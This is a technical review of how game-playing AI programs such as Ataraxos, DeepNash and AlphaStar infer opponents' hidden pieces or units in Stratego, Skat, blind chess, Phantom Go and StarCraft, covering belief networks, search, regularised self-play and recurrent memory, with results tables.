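new π(a) is proportional to [e^q(a) × ρ(a)^α × π(a)^β]^(1/(α + β)).

Here q(a) is the average value of move a, and π(a) is the probability the move network gave it. ρ(a) is its probability under a reference policy that picks a random movable piece and then a random move for that piece. The constants α = 0.002 and β = 0.02 control how close the new probabilities stay to these two policies.

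Suppose the reference policy gives two legal moves equal probability. The move network assigns 60% to the first and 40% to the second, but the playouts average 0.10 for the first and 0.14 for the second. This difference is worth only two percentage points of win rate, yet it raises the second move's probability from 40% to 81%. Ataraxos remains unpredictable because it still plays the first move 19% of the time.

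The pull towards the move network's own policy is essential. Without it (β = 0), a difference of 0.01 would make one move about 150 times as likely as the other, and Ataraxos would nearly always play whatever looked best. Sokota and colleagues tested this version and found it far weaker than the move network playing without search. They explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

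The fourth step applies the same kind of update as training does, but only to the current decision. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) proposed this approach as an alternative to searching over public belief states, which takes more computation as the number of possible hidden states grows. More computation helps this approach only up to a point, because the search imitates a single step of training.

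### Why the sampled pieces must stay hidden

Once a program has sampled a possible arrangement, it could solve the game as if every piece were face up. Researchers call this *determinization*. It lets the program use ordinary chess-style search in a game with hidden information, but it also causes an error called *strategy fusion*.

Suppose a Stratego player can step between two hidden pieces and attack one of them on the next turn. One is the Flag and the other is a Bomb, and each is equally likely to be the Flag. Attacking the Flag wins, and in this position attacking the Bomb loses. Another move avoids the gamble and has a value of 0.5.

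A solver that sees the pieces will attack left when the Flag is on the left and right when it is on the right. It wins in both arrangements, so it gives the step a value of +1 and prefers it to the quiet move. But the real player must choose a side without knowing where the Flag is, and will win and lose equally often, for an average of 0. The solver has combined "attack left" and "attack right" into a strategy that a player who can't see the Flag could not follow. Drawing more arrangements doesn't help, because the solver wins in all of them. *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games* (2017) notes that such errors also spread to earlier moves and distort their values.

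Ataraxos avoids this error because its move network chooses each player's moves in a playout using only what that player could have observed, without the sampled types of the other side's hidden pieces. The two arrangements look the same to the attacking player, so the network attacks left with the same probability in both. The average is 0 whatever that probability is, so the quiet move scores higher.

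Other programs reduce the error without removing it. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) describes a method that keeps the pieces or cards hidden for the first part of each search and reveals them later. This improved play most in games where strategy fusion is most harmful.

### How much the learned belief adds

Sokota and colleagues tested how much the belief network contributes by replacing it with the belief that would be correct if the opponent set up and moved at random. They measured playing strength in Elo points, where a 70-point lead corresponds to scoring about 60%.

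| Version of Ataraxos | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone, without search | 2095 | 2091 to 2100 |
| Search with the random-play belief | 2148 | 2108 to 2188 |
| Search with the learned belief | 2218 | 2177 to 2266 |

Search helps even when its guesses use almost nothing that the opponent's behaviour might reveal. The learned belief adds another 70 points, more than half of the total gain. The last two intervals overlap between 2177 and 2188, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but the overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 31 points and a plausible range of roughly 10 to 130.

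Behavioural inference therefore seems to help Ataraxos, but modestly. The 70 points measure only what the program gains by using behaviour to choose its guesses. The move network also receives the records of threats and retreats, and may have learned to run from a piece that behaves like a Marshal. The version with the random-play belief would still have that ability, so the 70 points don't include its benefit.

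A skilled Stratego player also tries to give little away. Human players who faced Ataraxos said that its pieces were harder to read than a person's. In cooperative games, players want their actions to be informative, so a network should be able to learn more from them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested this in *Learned Belief Search* (2021) using Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. Their network predicted a player's own hand one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest. It was considerably more accurate than a belief based only on the hints and the cards already seen, which shows that it had learned from the partner's choices. It was less accurate than an exact belief calculated from the partner's policy, especially late in the game.

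This gap made little difference to the scores. The basic policy averaged 24.08 out of 25 points, search with the exact belief averaged 24.52, and search with the learned belief averaged 24.48 in less than a quarter of the time the exact method took. With seven cards per hand instead of five, the exact method ran out of memory, while the learned belief still raised the average from 23.67 to 24.26.

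### Guessing cards in Skat

Some programs for the German card game Skat feed a learned belief into a search that looks at the hidden cards. Three players receive ten cards each from a pack of 32, and the other two cards lie face down. One player, the soloist, then plays against the other two. In the usual types of game, the soloist tries to win tricks containing valuable cards, but in a *null* game the soloist must lose every trick.

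Solinas, Rebstock and Buro (2019), in *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games*, trained a network on 20 million games between humans to predict each card's location separately. The program then lists every possible deal, up to 42 million, and weights each one by multiplying the probabilities of its card locations. It draws deals using these weights and solves each one with all the cards visible. It gained about 8 points per game when one suit was trumps, and about 10 in null games, against a version of the same program that weighted every possible deal equally.

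Because the program lists only legal deals, it never puts the same card in two hands. But it can't represent a belief that a player has either the jack of clubs or the jack of spades but not both, as Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games*. Their method uses Bayes' rule directly. For each deal it considers, it multiplies the probabilities that human-like players would have made each observed bid and card play. The resulting program beat the earlier one by 2.3 points per game in suit games and 1.6 in null games, but took about five times as long to choose a move.

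Rebstock and colleagues also tested a program that cheated by giving the true deal a probability of 100%. It lost to the program with separate card predictions by 3.3 points per game in suit games and by 8.5 in *grand* games, where only the jacks are trumps, but won by 9.8 in null games. The researchers don't explain these results. One possible reason is that the search assumes every player can see all the cards. If the true deal can't be won against perfect defence, all moves look equally bad, and the program has no reason to prefer one that real defenders might answer wrongly. Averaging over several deals can make some moves score better than others again.

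Some Skat programs use hand-written rules instead of a learned network. *Inner-Learning* (Edelkamp, 2026) describes one with 139 rules. Some are pure deduction, such as the rule that a player who fails to follow suit has no cards left in that suit. Others assume sensible play, such as the rule that a defender who throws away a ten on a lost trick doesn't have the ace of the same suit. The program treats both rules as certain, although a careless or cunning opponent could break the second. The new rule set raised the program's win rate from 84.65% to 85.84% over more than 80,000 games.

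### Weighting boards in blind chess and Go

In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, players can't see the opponent's pieces, but before each move they may look at one three-by-three area of the board. A program can usually list every board consistent with what it has seen, and the average list has about 1,100 boards. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024), in *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, trained a network to estimate which of these boards are likely. The network maps the player's observations and each board to points in a 512-dimensional space. Training moves the true board's point closer to the observations' point than the other boards' points. The network ranked the true board first in 52.91% of test positions.

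Their program asks Stockfish for the best move on each board, evaluates each of these moves on all the boards, and chooses the one with the highest weighted average. Bertram and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. White knows that a black knight has moved to one of two squares and can capture the white king from either. On each board, the best move is to take the knight with a pawn, but each square requires a different pawn. Taking on the wrong square loses the king, so with equal weights each capture has an average value of 0. Moving the king to safety is worth 0.99 on both boards, but the program never considers this move because it isn't the best move on either board.

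The program reached fifth place on the game's public leaderboard. It did best with moderate weights, which favoured the likely boards without ignoring the rest. Trusting only the most likely board, or weighting all boards almost equally, gave worse results.

*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar network to Phantom Go on a nine-by-nine board and Dark Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In both games, players can't see each other's stones. The program, also called MAPLE, picks 50 possible positions at random, keeps the five most likely according to its network, and searches them in a single shared tree. Because each branch of the tree applies to all five positions, the program can't plan a different reply for each, which reduces strategy fusion. The baseline, AlphaZe**, searches five random positions separately and combines the results.

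| Program | Elo in Phantom Go | Elo in Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZe** (separate searches, random positions) | 1,063 | 1,130 |
| MAPLE with random positions | 1,209 | 1,076 |
| MAPLE with learned selection | 1,354 | 1,266 |

The shared tree helped in Phantom Go but not in Dark Hex. Learned selection helped in both, adding 145 points in one game and 190 in the other. Those two gains are larger than the 70 points in Stratego, but the experiments aren't directly comparable. MAPLE used its selection network throughout self-play training, so better guesses also improved the games it learned from. MAPLE also considers only five positions, so each bad guess does more damage than it would among the dozens that Ataraxos considers.

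### Opponents who play differently

Ataraxos's belief network learned only from Ataraxos's own games, so it estimates probabilities as if the opponent set up and moved pieces the way Ataraxos does. Humans play differently. For example, Ataraxos puts its Flag in a back corner more often than humans do, so at the start of a game the network will tend to overestimate the chance that a human's Flag is there.

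To reduce the problem, Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network with *dropout*, which switches off a random 20% of the network's internal signals at each training step. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one signal, which should help it make reasonable predictions in the unfamiliar positions that human opponents create. But dropout adds no information about how humans play, and the published ablations don't test its effect separately.

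Hu and colleagues' belief network for Hanabi assumed that the partner followed the basic policy without search. That assumption was wrong when both players searched, and the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. Ataraxos's version for Hanabi uses the same type of belief network, but it scores higher when both players search (24.65) than when only one does (24.61). This is probably because its search changes the policy by a limited amount, so each player's belief about the other stays nearly correct.

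A program can also learn from its actual opponents. The Skat networks learned from human games, and the blind chess network receives the opponent's name as an input if it is one of the 50 most common in the data. That network ranked the true board first in 93% of positions against a program that follows a few fixed attacks, but in only 39% against the top-ranked program. But Rebstock and colleagues point out that relying on such inferences makes a program easier to exploit.

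Ataraxos's assumption got a hard test in 2025, when the program played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Niemeijer played 20 games over three weeks, earned a bonus for every win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If its belief about human opponents had a serious weakness, Niemeijer did not find a reliable way to exploit it.

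Niemeijer also played Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per side, against the program without search and then with it. The move network alone beat him by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search and a belief network, the program won a second series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although he had by then played 50 games against the same setup network. The difference between the two series is small enough to be chance. The first result shows that a network can beat a world champion without sampling guesses about his hidden pieces.

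## DeepNash: Stratego with no belief component

DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, learned Stratego by playing about 5.5 billion games against itself. It runs one neural network on the current position and uses the resulting probabilities to pick a move. Unlike Ataraxos, it doesn't sample guesses about the opponent's pieces or play out possible continuations. Perolat and colleagues call the method "model-free" and say they do not build "an explicit opponent model tracking belief space". They considered Stratego's hidden state too large for existing search methods, and thought modelling the opponent's pieces would be ineffective early in the game, when DeepNash knows little about them.

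DeepNash's only search is a safety check, used in matches, that looks two moves ahead for blunders. It treats any hidden enemy piece involved as the type that suits DeepNash best, then finds the most damaging reply that is certain to be safe for the opponent. If the result is still clearly worse than the current position, the check removes the move. The check uses which piece types are possible but not how likely each one is, and it affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns in its matches against humans.

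### A network without memory

The paper describes DeepNash's network layer by layer, and none of the layers is recurrent. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, updates an internal vector at every step and carries it forward. People often assume that DeepNash has this kind of memory, perhaps because the paper's account of the training system mentions an LSTM state and "beliefs/memory". Nearly all the layers are convolutional, meaning that they calculate new values for each square from that square and its neighbours. The network shrinks the board to a coarser grid and expands it again, so that distant squares can affect each other. It then chooses which piece to move, and a second pass chooses where to move it.

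The network therefore starts afresh at every decision, and anything it can use from earlier in the game has to be in its input. That input is a stack of 82 ten-by-ten grids:

| Number of grids | What they contain |
|---|---|
| 12 | DeepNash's own pieces, with one grid for each type |
| 12 | The probability that each enemy piece is of each type |
| 12 | The same probabilities for DeepNash's own pieces, as the opponent sees them |
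| 40 | The last 40 moves, with one grid for each |
| 6 | The squares no piece can enter, how close the game is to an automatic draw, the phase of play and the piece selected to move |

Each move grid has −1 on the square a piece left and +1 on the square it entered. If the move was an attack, a different negative number shows the attacker's type.

### What the program deduces for the network

The program calculates the type probabilities by simple counting before the network runs. A revealed piece has a single possible type. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that has moved several squares at once must be a Scout. The program treats all arrangements that fit these facts as equally likely.

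Suppose ten enemy pieces have moved, each by one square, and no piece has been in a battle. As in the earlier example, each of the ten is the Marshal with probability 1/33, or 3%. The 30 pieces that haven't moved must include all six Bombs, so each of them is a Bomb with probability 6/30, or 20%. (The formula that Perolat and colleagues print gives 15% for this second figure, because it doesn't allow for the ten pieces that can no longer be Bombs. It therefore disagrees slightly with their own definition.)

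The DeepNash paper calls these deductions "policy independent" because they assume only that moves are legal, not that they are sensible. In this report's terms, the probabilities are still a belief, but one that would be correct only for an opponent who sets up and moves at random. DeepNash receives this crude belief as an input but has no component that uses the opponent's behaviour to improve it.

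Any such improvement has to happen inside the network. If a hidden piece has just chased a General, the type grids give it a 3% chance of being the Marshal, the same as if it had just run away from a Sergeant. Only the move grids differ. The network has to learn from experience that the piece that chased the General is more dangerous.

### Evidence older than 40 moves

Forty moves is only about 20 turns per player, and Stratego games often last hundreds of moves, so evidence from a player's earlier behaviour can be lost while it is still useful.

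Suppose the opponent knows which piece is DeepNash's Marshal. A hidden enemy piece moves next to it, but on the next turn the opponent moves a different piece. A Spy would almost certainly have attacked, because it defeats the Marshal if it attacks first. A human player would conclude that the piece isn't the Spy and could remember this for the rest of the game. DeepNash's network can infer this only while the moves are still in its input. If 12 movable enemy pieces are still hidden, the type grids have given this piece a 1/12 chance of being the Spy all along. Once the moves drop out, nothing in the input corrects that figure. Ataraxos, by contrast, keeps a permanent record of pieces that could have attacked but didn't.

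Perolat and colleagues noticed this problem in games against humans and wrote three rules to reduce it. The program assumes that a player always takes the chance to

- capture a revealed Marshal with the Spy
- capture a revealed General or Colonel with the Marshal, when the Marshal would then be safe
- capture a revealed Colonel with the General, when the General would then be safe

If a piece passes up one of these attacks, the program sets the probability of the corresponding type to zero for the rest of the game. The version that played humans therefore made some explicit inferences from behaviour, using handwritten rules. It treated these rules as certain, although DeepNash itself sometimes breaks them in self-play.

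The rules apply to both players' pieces, and their main effect seems to have been on DeepNash's bluffing. Because they record what a human could have worked out about DeepNash's own pieces, DeepNash is less likely, for example, to try to pass off a piece as the Spy after that piece has ignored a Marshal. The rules made no significant difference when DeepNash played against a version of itself without them.

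### Regularised Nash Dynamics

DeepNash learned from the results of games against itself, with no human examples. Self-play can cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* that the remedy that has worked is to pull each player's policy towards a fixed reference policy. DeepNash uses a version of this called *Regularised Nash Dynamics*, or R-NaD, which repeats three steps.

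1. **Change the reward.** Suppose a player takes action a and the opponent takes action b. If r is the player's ordinary reward, the new one is

   r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(b) / π′_ref(b)).

Here π and π_ref are the player's current and reference policies, and π′ and π′_ref are the opponent's. The constant η is 0.2 in DeepNash. A player who raises the probability of an action from 10% in the reference policy to 40% loses 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28, of reward each time they take it. The opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

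2. **Learn until the policies settle.** The probability of each action changes at the rate

   π(a) × [Q(a) − average Q],

   where Q(a) is the expected new reward for action a, and the average is over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. Actions that do better than average become more common. The changed reward guarantees that the two policies settle at a single point instead of circling it.

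3. **Replace the reference.** The settled policies are not yet an equilibrium of the original game, because the reference has pulled them away from it. They become the new reference, and the process starts again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. The table starts from a reference policy of almost always choosing heads. The figures for the first round are theirs, and those for the other two rounds come from solving the same equations again.

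| | First player chooses heads | Second player chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 90% | 26% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

A neural network can't settle exactly, so DeepNash changes the reference gradually, moving to a new one every 10,000 training steps at first and every 100,000 later. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof of convergence assumes an exact solution in every round and does not directly apply to the neural version. The theory also assumes that players remember everything they have seen, but DeepNash's record covers only 40 moves. Nobody has measured how far DeepNash is from equilibrium, because finding the best reply to it would take too much computation.

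R-NaD may not be especially good at finding equilibria in practice either. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods over 7,000 training runs, using five games small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. R-NaD did not outperform general-purpose methods such as PPO, which raise the probability of actions that turn out well and limit the size of each change. Each run lasted only 10 million steps, and other settings might have helped R-NaD. But Yu and colleagues also found that R-NaD fell behind in larger games, and that replacing the learning rule in its second step with PPO removed much of the gap. If DeepNash's network does respond sensibly to evidence about hidden pieces, the reason is probably not peculiar to R-NaD, and learning from rewards, which all these methods do, may be enough.

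### How rewards can replace an explicit belief

While learning to choose moves, DeepNash also learns to predict the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Perolat and colleagues define the value of an observation o as

v(o) = sum of reach(h) × v(h) / sum of reach(h),

where both sums cover every situation h that looks like o to the player, and reach(h) is its reach probability. For a player who remembers the whole game, the correct value is therefore an average weighted by belief.

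DeepNash never calculates those weights. In self-play, likely situations simply come up more often than unlikely ones, so the average result already reflects them.

Take the General from the earlier example, approached by a hidden piece that is the Marshal 44% of the time. Suppose that standing still leads to an average result of −0.5 if the piece is the Marshal and +0.1 if it isn't, while running away averages −0.05 overall. Over many games, standing still averages

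0.44 × (−0.5) + 0.56 × 0.1 = −0.16,

so training makes the network more likely to run. If bluffs were more common and the piece were the Marshal only 14% of the time, standing still would average +0.02, and training would favour that instead. The network ends up responding to the approach as a player with the correct belief would, even though nobody has specified a belief or trained the network to produce one.

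But the network need not contain the number 44%. It would get the same reward here by simply moving away from hidden pieces that approach. The predicted value doesn't reveal a belief either, because it combines the probability of each outcome with how good or bad that outcome is. If losing the General to the Marshal meant losing the game (−1), a 24% chance of the Marshal would also give −0.16.

The frequencies come from self-play, as they do for Ataraxos's belief network, so DeepNash's responses suit opponents who approach and bluff about as often as it does.

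### Valuing its own secrets

The main evidence that DeepNash takes hidden information into account comes from individual positions in its games against humans. In one, DeepNash had lost a Major and a Colonel, while its opponent still had every piece of those ranks or higher. But DeepNash had identified the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors. None of its own remaining pieces had been revealed, and only two had moved. The network valued the position at +0.403, which corresponds to about a 70% chance of winning if a draw counts as half a win, and DeepNash went on to win.

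This is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on more than material. Perolat and colleagues plausibly attribute the high value to the difference in what the two players know. But they don't report how far the value would fall if DeepNash's pieces were face up, so it is unclear how much hiding them contributed. One win is also too little evidence to tell whether 70% was accurate.

Even if their explanation is right, the position doesn't show that the network estimates what the opponent is hiding. The enemy pieces that mattered most were already revealed, so their types were in the input. The input also reflected the opponent's ignorance, because 12 of the grids describe how much the opponent can deduce about DeepNash's pieces. In self-play, players with many hidden pieces and few strong hidden enemies presumably win more often, and a network could learn this without estimating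 the types of the enemy pieces that remain hidden.

In another game, DeepNash could have captured a Captain with its hidden General, but its policy gave that move zero probability and split the probability among three other moves. Perolat and colleagues suggest that keeping the General's identity secret was probably worth more than a Captain. If so, the policy gave up an immediate gain for a benefit that might come much later.

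The refusal is weaker evidence than the valuation because several motives could produce it. The capture might have drawn the General out of position. DeepNash also discards any move its network gives less than a 3% chance, so the network may have given the capture some small probability. If secrecy was the reason, the decision still concerned what the opponent knew about DeepNash's General rather than what DeepNash knew about the opponent's pieces. A player can learn to hide a strong piece simply because opponents avoid it once they have seen it.

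The same is true of DeepNash's bluffs. In one game, it moved a hidden Scout close to the opponent's Marshal, as if the Scout were a Spy, which let its Major capture a Lieutenant a few moves later. Such a bluff exploits the opponent's inferences about DeepNash's pieces. Showing that DeepNash makes inferences about its opponent's pieces would require keeping the board and the type probabilities fixed, changing only how a hidden enemy piece had recently behaved, and seeing whether DeepNash's moves changed in a sensible way. None of these examples includes that comparison.

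### Results against humans

In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games platform, and won 42 (84%). This put it third in the platform's rankings, both for that year and for all time. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. Ataraxos later scored about the same against five of those programs, so those five are too weak to distinguish good players from excellent ones.

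Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon result overstates DeepNash's strength, for four reasons:

- Most serious players had left Gravon by then. Its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people, and DeepNash's opponents were far below the top human level.
- The opponents didn't know that they were taking part in an official evaluation, so they may not have tried their hardest.
- They didn't know that they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses typical of programs.
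- They didn't know that its strategy was fixed, and that a trick that worked once would be safe to repeat.

Sokota and colleagues developed Ataraxos, so they have an interest in the comparison, but later results support them. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash played demonstration games against attendees, winning 19 and losing 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Pim Niemeijer. With so few games, its true win rate against that field could be from about 50% to 80%. DeepNash was clearly a strong player, but there is no good evidence that it matched the best humans.

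Ataraxos has since played better Stratego than any human, at a small fraction of the cost. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based partly on one developer's memory of how long it took. They proposed a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. This also makes it hard to examine the network for signs of a belief.

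Ataraxos's advantage over DeepNash should not be credited mainly to its belief network. Ataraxos also has a different kind of move network, a more efficient training method and a much longer record of how each piece has behaved. The learned belief accounted for only part of the improvement from its search.

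## AlphaStar: remembering what has gone out of sight

DeepNash's network receives only the last 40 moves, plus whatever its program has deduced about each piece. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, has a recurrent memory instead. It has no separate component for estimating where hidden enemy units are, so it relies on this memory to account for units that have gone out of sight. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's official online ladder, and ranked above 99.8% of human players.

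### Too many hidden states and too little time

*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues, 2018) roughly estimates how many states a single StarCraft unit can be in. It assumes 15 continuous properties, such as position and health, with 100 possible values each, and 50 yes-or-no properties, which gives 100^15 × 2^50, or about 10^45 states. An opponent's army of 50 units could therefore be in any of about (10^45)^50 = 10^2250 states, compared with about 10^33 for a Stratego setup. (The paper's total for both armies, 100^(10^45), seems to be a slip, because its figures give 10^4500.) Most of these states are very unlikely, but there are still far too many to list.

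The hidden state also changes constantly, because an army can grow, split up or cross the map unseen. To keep an exact belief about that state, a program would have to simulate every possible army several times a second, using an assumed policy for an opponent with an enormous choice of actions. AlphaStar itself has about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

### What AlphaStar receives

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how the network gets from an observation to an action:

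1. It receives an overview map and a list of visible units with their properties. Enemy units hidden by the fog of war are not on the list. For visible enemy units outside the area that AlphaStar's camera is showing, the list gives little more than the position.
2. A self-attention mechanism processes the list. It calculates a new description of each unit by combining information from all the others, so the description of a damaged tank can reflect the enemies around it.
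3. The network combines the result with the map and other information, and feeds it into a deep LSTM, the recurrent memory.
4. Using the LSTM's output, the network chooses what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking again.

Attention works only on the units in the current list. When an enemy tank drives back into the fog, it drops out of the list, and only the LSTM can retain information about it. David Silver, one of AlphaStar's developers, said in 2019 that the program reasons about its opponent only implicitly, by learning whatever behaviour works best, without trying to model what the opponent sees.

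### How an LSTM keeps and discards information

LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It stores a vector of numbers called cells. In the version that is now standard, the network calculates four quantities for each cell at every step, from the new input x and its own previous output h:

f = σ(W_f x + U_f h + b_f)

i = σ(W_i x + U_i h + b_i)

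o = σ(W_o x + U_o h + b_o)

g = tanh(W_g x + U_g h + b_g)

The W, U and b terms are weights that the network learns in training. The function σ gives a number between 0 and 1, and tanh gives a number between −1 and 1. The cell c and the output h then change as follows:

new c = f × old c + i × g

new h = o × tanh(new c)

The *forget gate* f sets how much of the old value to keep, the *input gate* i sets how much of the candidate value g to add, and the *output gate* o sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives.

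Suppose a scout sees a Dark Shrine, the building that lets an opponent train invisible soldiers called Dark Templar, and then dies. Suppose also that the building disappears completely from the network's input, although the game keeps showing human players buildings where they last saw them, as Liu (2021) notes in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*. The table gives invented numbers for a single cell to show what an LSTM could do. Nobody has found such a cell in AlphaStar.

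| Moment | f | i | g | Cell c | o | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scout arrives | – | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| The scout sees the building | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 300 steps later, nothing new seen | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.633 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| The network is choosing what to build | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.633 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| A new scout finds the building destroyed | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

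AlphaStar waits about 0.37 seconds between observations on average, so 300 steps take nearly two minutes. With a forget gate of 0.999, the cell keeps most of its value over those steps, because 0.999^300 is 0.74. With a gate of 0.99, the value would have dropped to 0.04. The output gate opens when the network has to choose what to build. The larger output could make the network more likely to build a detector, which reveals invisible units.

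This cell stores little more than the deduction that the opponent has had a Dark Shrine. An LSTM can also update an estimate of how many Dark Templar are on the way, even when nothing new is visible. If f is 1 and i × g stays at 0.002, a cell rises by 0.6 over the same 300 steps, which could represent an army growing out of sight.

How much AlphaStar gains from its memory is unknown. Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of the architecture with and without attention and several other components, but they didn't test one without the LSTM.

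### A critic that sees both sides

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games and then improved by playing against other versions of itself. In this second stage it used a *critic*, which predicts the result of the game as a number from −1 to +1, as DeepNash's network does. Training makes an action more likely if the game then goes better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it goes worse. AlphaStar's critic receives the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own, so it has information about units that AlphaStar can't see.

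This isn't cheating, because AlphaStar doesn't use the critic in matches. The policy never receives the opponent's observations, even in training. But could the critic still teach the policy to act on information it doesn't have? In the simplest form of this training, the answer is no. The update after action a is proportional to

(result − V) × ∇ log π(a),

where V is the critic's prediction, π(a) is the probability of the action, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make the action more likely. Averaged over all actions, the part of the update that contains V is

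V × sum of π(a) × ∇ log π(a) = V × ∇(sum of π(a)) = V × ∇1 = 0.

This holds for any V that doesn't depend on the action chosen. The policy doesn't take the hidden state as input, so V can depend on that state without changing the average update.

Take a player who must decide whether to build a detector and, as far as the player can tell, has a 25% chance of facing an invisible attack. These invented results assume that the policy currently builds one half the time:

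| | Attack coming (25%) | No attack (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result with a detector | +0.2 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Result without a detector | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.05 |
| Prediction by a critic that sees the opponent | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Prediction by a critic that doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the informed critic, the result of building a detector is 0.5 better than predicted if the attack is coming and 0.1 worse if it isn't. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.05, the same as with the uninformed critic. Training with either critic leads the policy to build more detectors, but can't lead it to build them only when an attack is coming, because the policy receives the same observations in both situations. If an attack is more likely after a scout sees a certain building, the policy can learn to respond to that sighting.

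The informed critic's advantage is that it makes the results less noisy. If the opponent already has twice as many hidden units, the critic expects a loss, and training doesn't blame the loss on whatever AlphaStar did last. (AlphaStar's actual updates are more complicated and also use the critic's predictions for later positions, so the proof above doesn't apply to them exactly. Vinyals and colleagues say that they accepted some bias in return for less noise.)

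To measure the effect of an informed critic, the researchers trained agents with and without one against a fixed set of ten opponents. The agent trained with the critic won 82% of its games, and the agent trained without it won 22%. Both agents received the same information while playing, so the 60-percentage-point difference came entirely from training. The test used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and limited training, so the gap might be smaller after longer training. The result also doesn't show that the better agent had learned to estimate hidden units, since less noisy training should improve every part of its play.

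### Training a network to predict hidden units

In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018), Gehring, Ju and colleagues at Facebook took a more direct approach, training a network to predict the numbers of hidden enemy units with the true numbers as targets. They worked with *StarCraft: Brood War*, the predecessor of StarCraft II. The prediction was an extra task for the network, whose main task was to choose between 25 ready-made strategies for a rule-based program. Every five seconds, an LSTM with 2,048 cells estimated the chance of winning with each strategy.

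They also compared two kinds of input. One counted only the enemy units currently in view, so any memory of earlier units had to come from the LSTM. The other used hand-written rules to count every enemy unit seen so far, except those the program had seen destroyed. The table shows each version's win rate against its training opponents and against versions of two programs, Locutus and McRave, that it had not faced in training.

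| Version | Training opponents | New Locutus | New McRave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change of strategy during the game | 79.3% | 38.7% | 55.6% |
| Visible units only | 87.8% | 63.5% | 70.6% |
| Visible units, with prediction task | 87.9% | 57.9% | 72.3% |
| Hand-written memory | 88.6% | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| Hand-written memory, with prediction task | 88.8% | 60.0% | 72.5% |

Changing strategy during the game helped a great deal. The hand-written memory added about one percentage point against the training opponents and had no consistent effect against the new ones. The LSTM may have learned to remember what mattered, or choosing between 25 strategies may not require much memory. The prediction task made no clear difference either. Its effects against the new opponents were no larger than the 3 to 8 percentage point variation between repeated sets of games.

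Yet in two example games, the network's estimate of the opponent's total army stayed close to the true figure, although the program could see only a small part of it. An LSTM can therefore contain a useful estimate of hidden units without the program winning more often.

Synnaeve and colleagues trained a separate network, called a *defogger*, on about 59,000 human games to predict the hidden units. The defogger divides the map into large squares and predicts how many units of each type are in each square, either now or up to 30 seconds later. These predictions are expected numbers and not a full belief, because they don't show which combinations of units are likely to occur together.

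They compared the network with simple rules like those StarCraft programs normally use, such as assuming that every unit is still where it was last seen. The F1 scores below, where 1 is perfect, combine the share of predictions that were right with the share of real units that were found.

| Time predicted | Hidden units, best rule | Hidden units, network | Enemy building types, best rule | Enemy building types, network |
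|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 seconds ahead | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 15 seconds ahead | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 30 seconds ahead | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The best rule for buildings is close to pure deduction. It keeps a list of every building type seen so far and adds any that the opponent must have needed to produce the units seen. When predicting 5 seconds ahead, this rule found 83% of the building types and the network found 93%, with about the same share of false alarms. To do better than the rule, the network must have learned how people usually play, which is behavioural inference. Oddly, the network did no better than the rule for the present, which should be easier to predict. Synnaeve and colleagues selected a separate network for each row, so some of the differences between rows may come from training.

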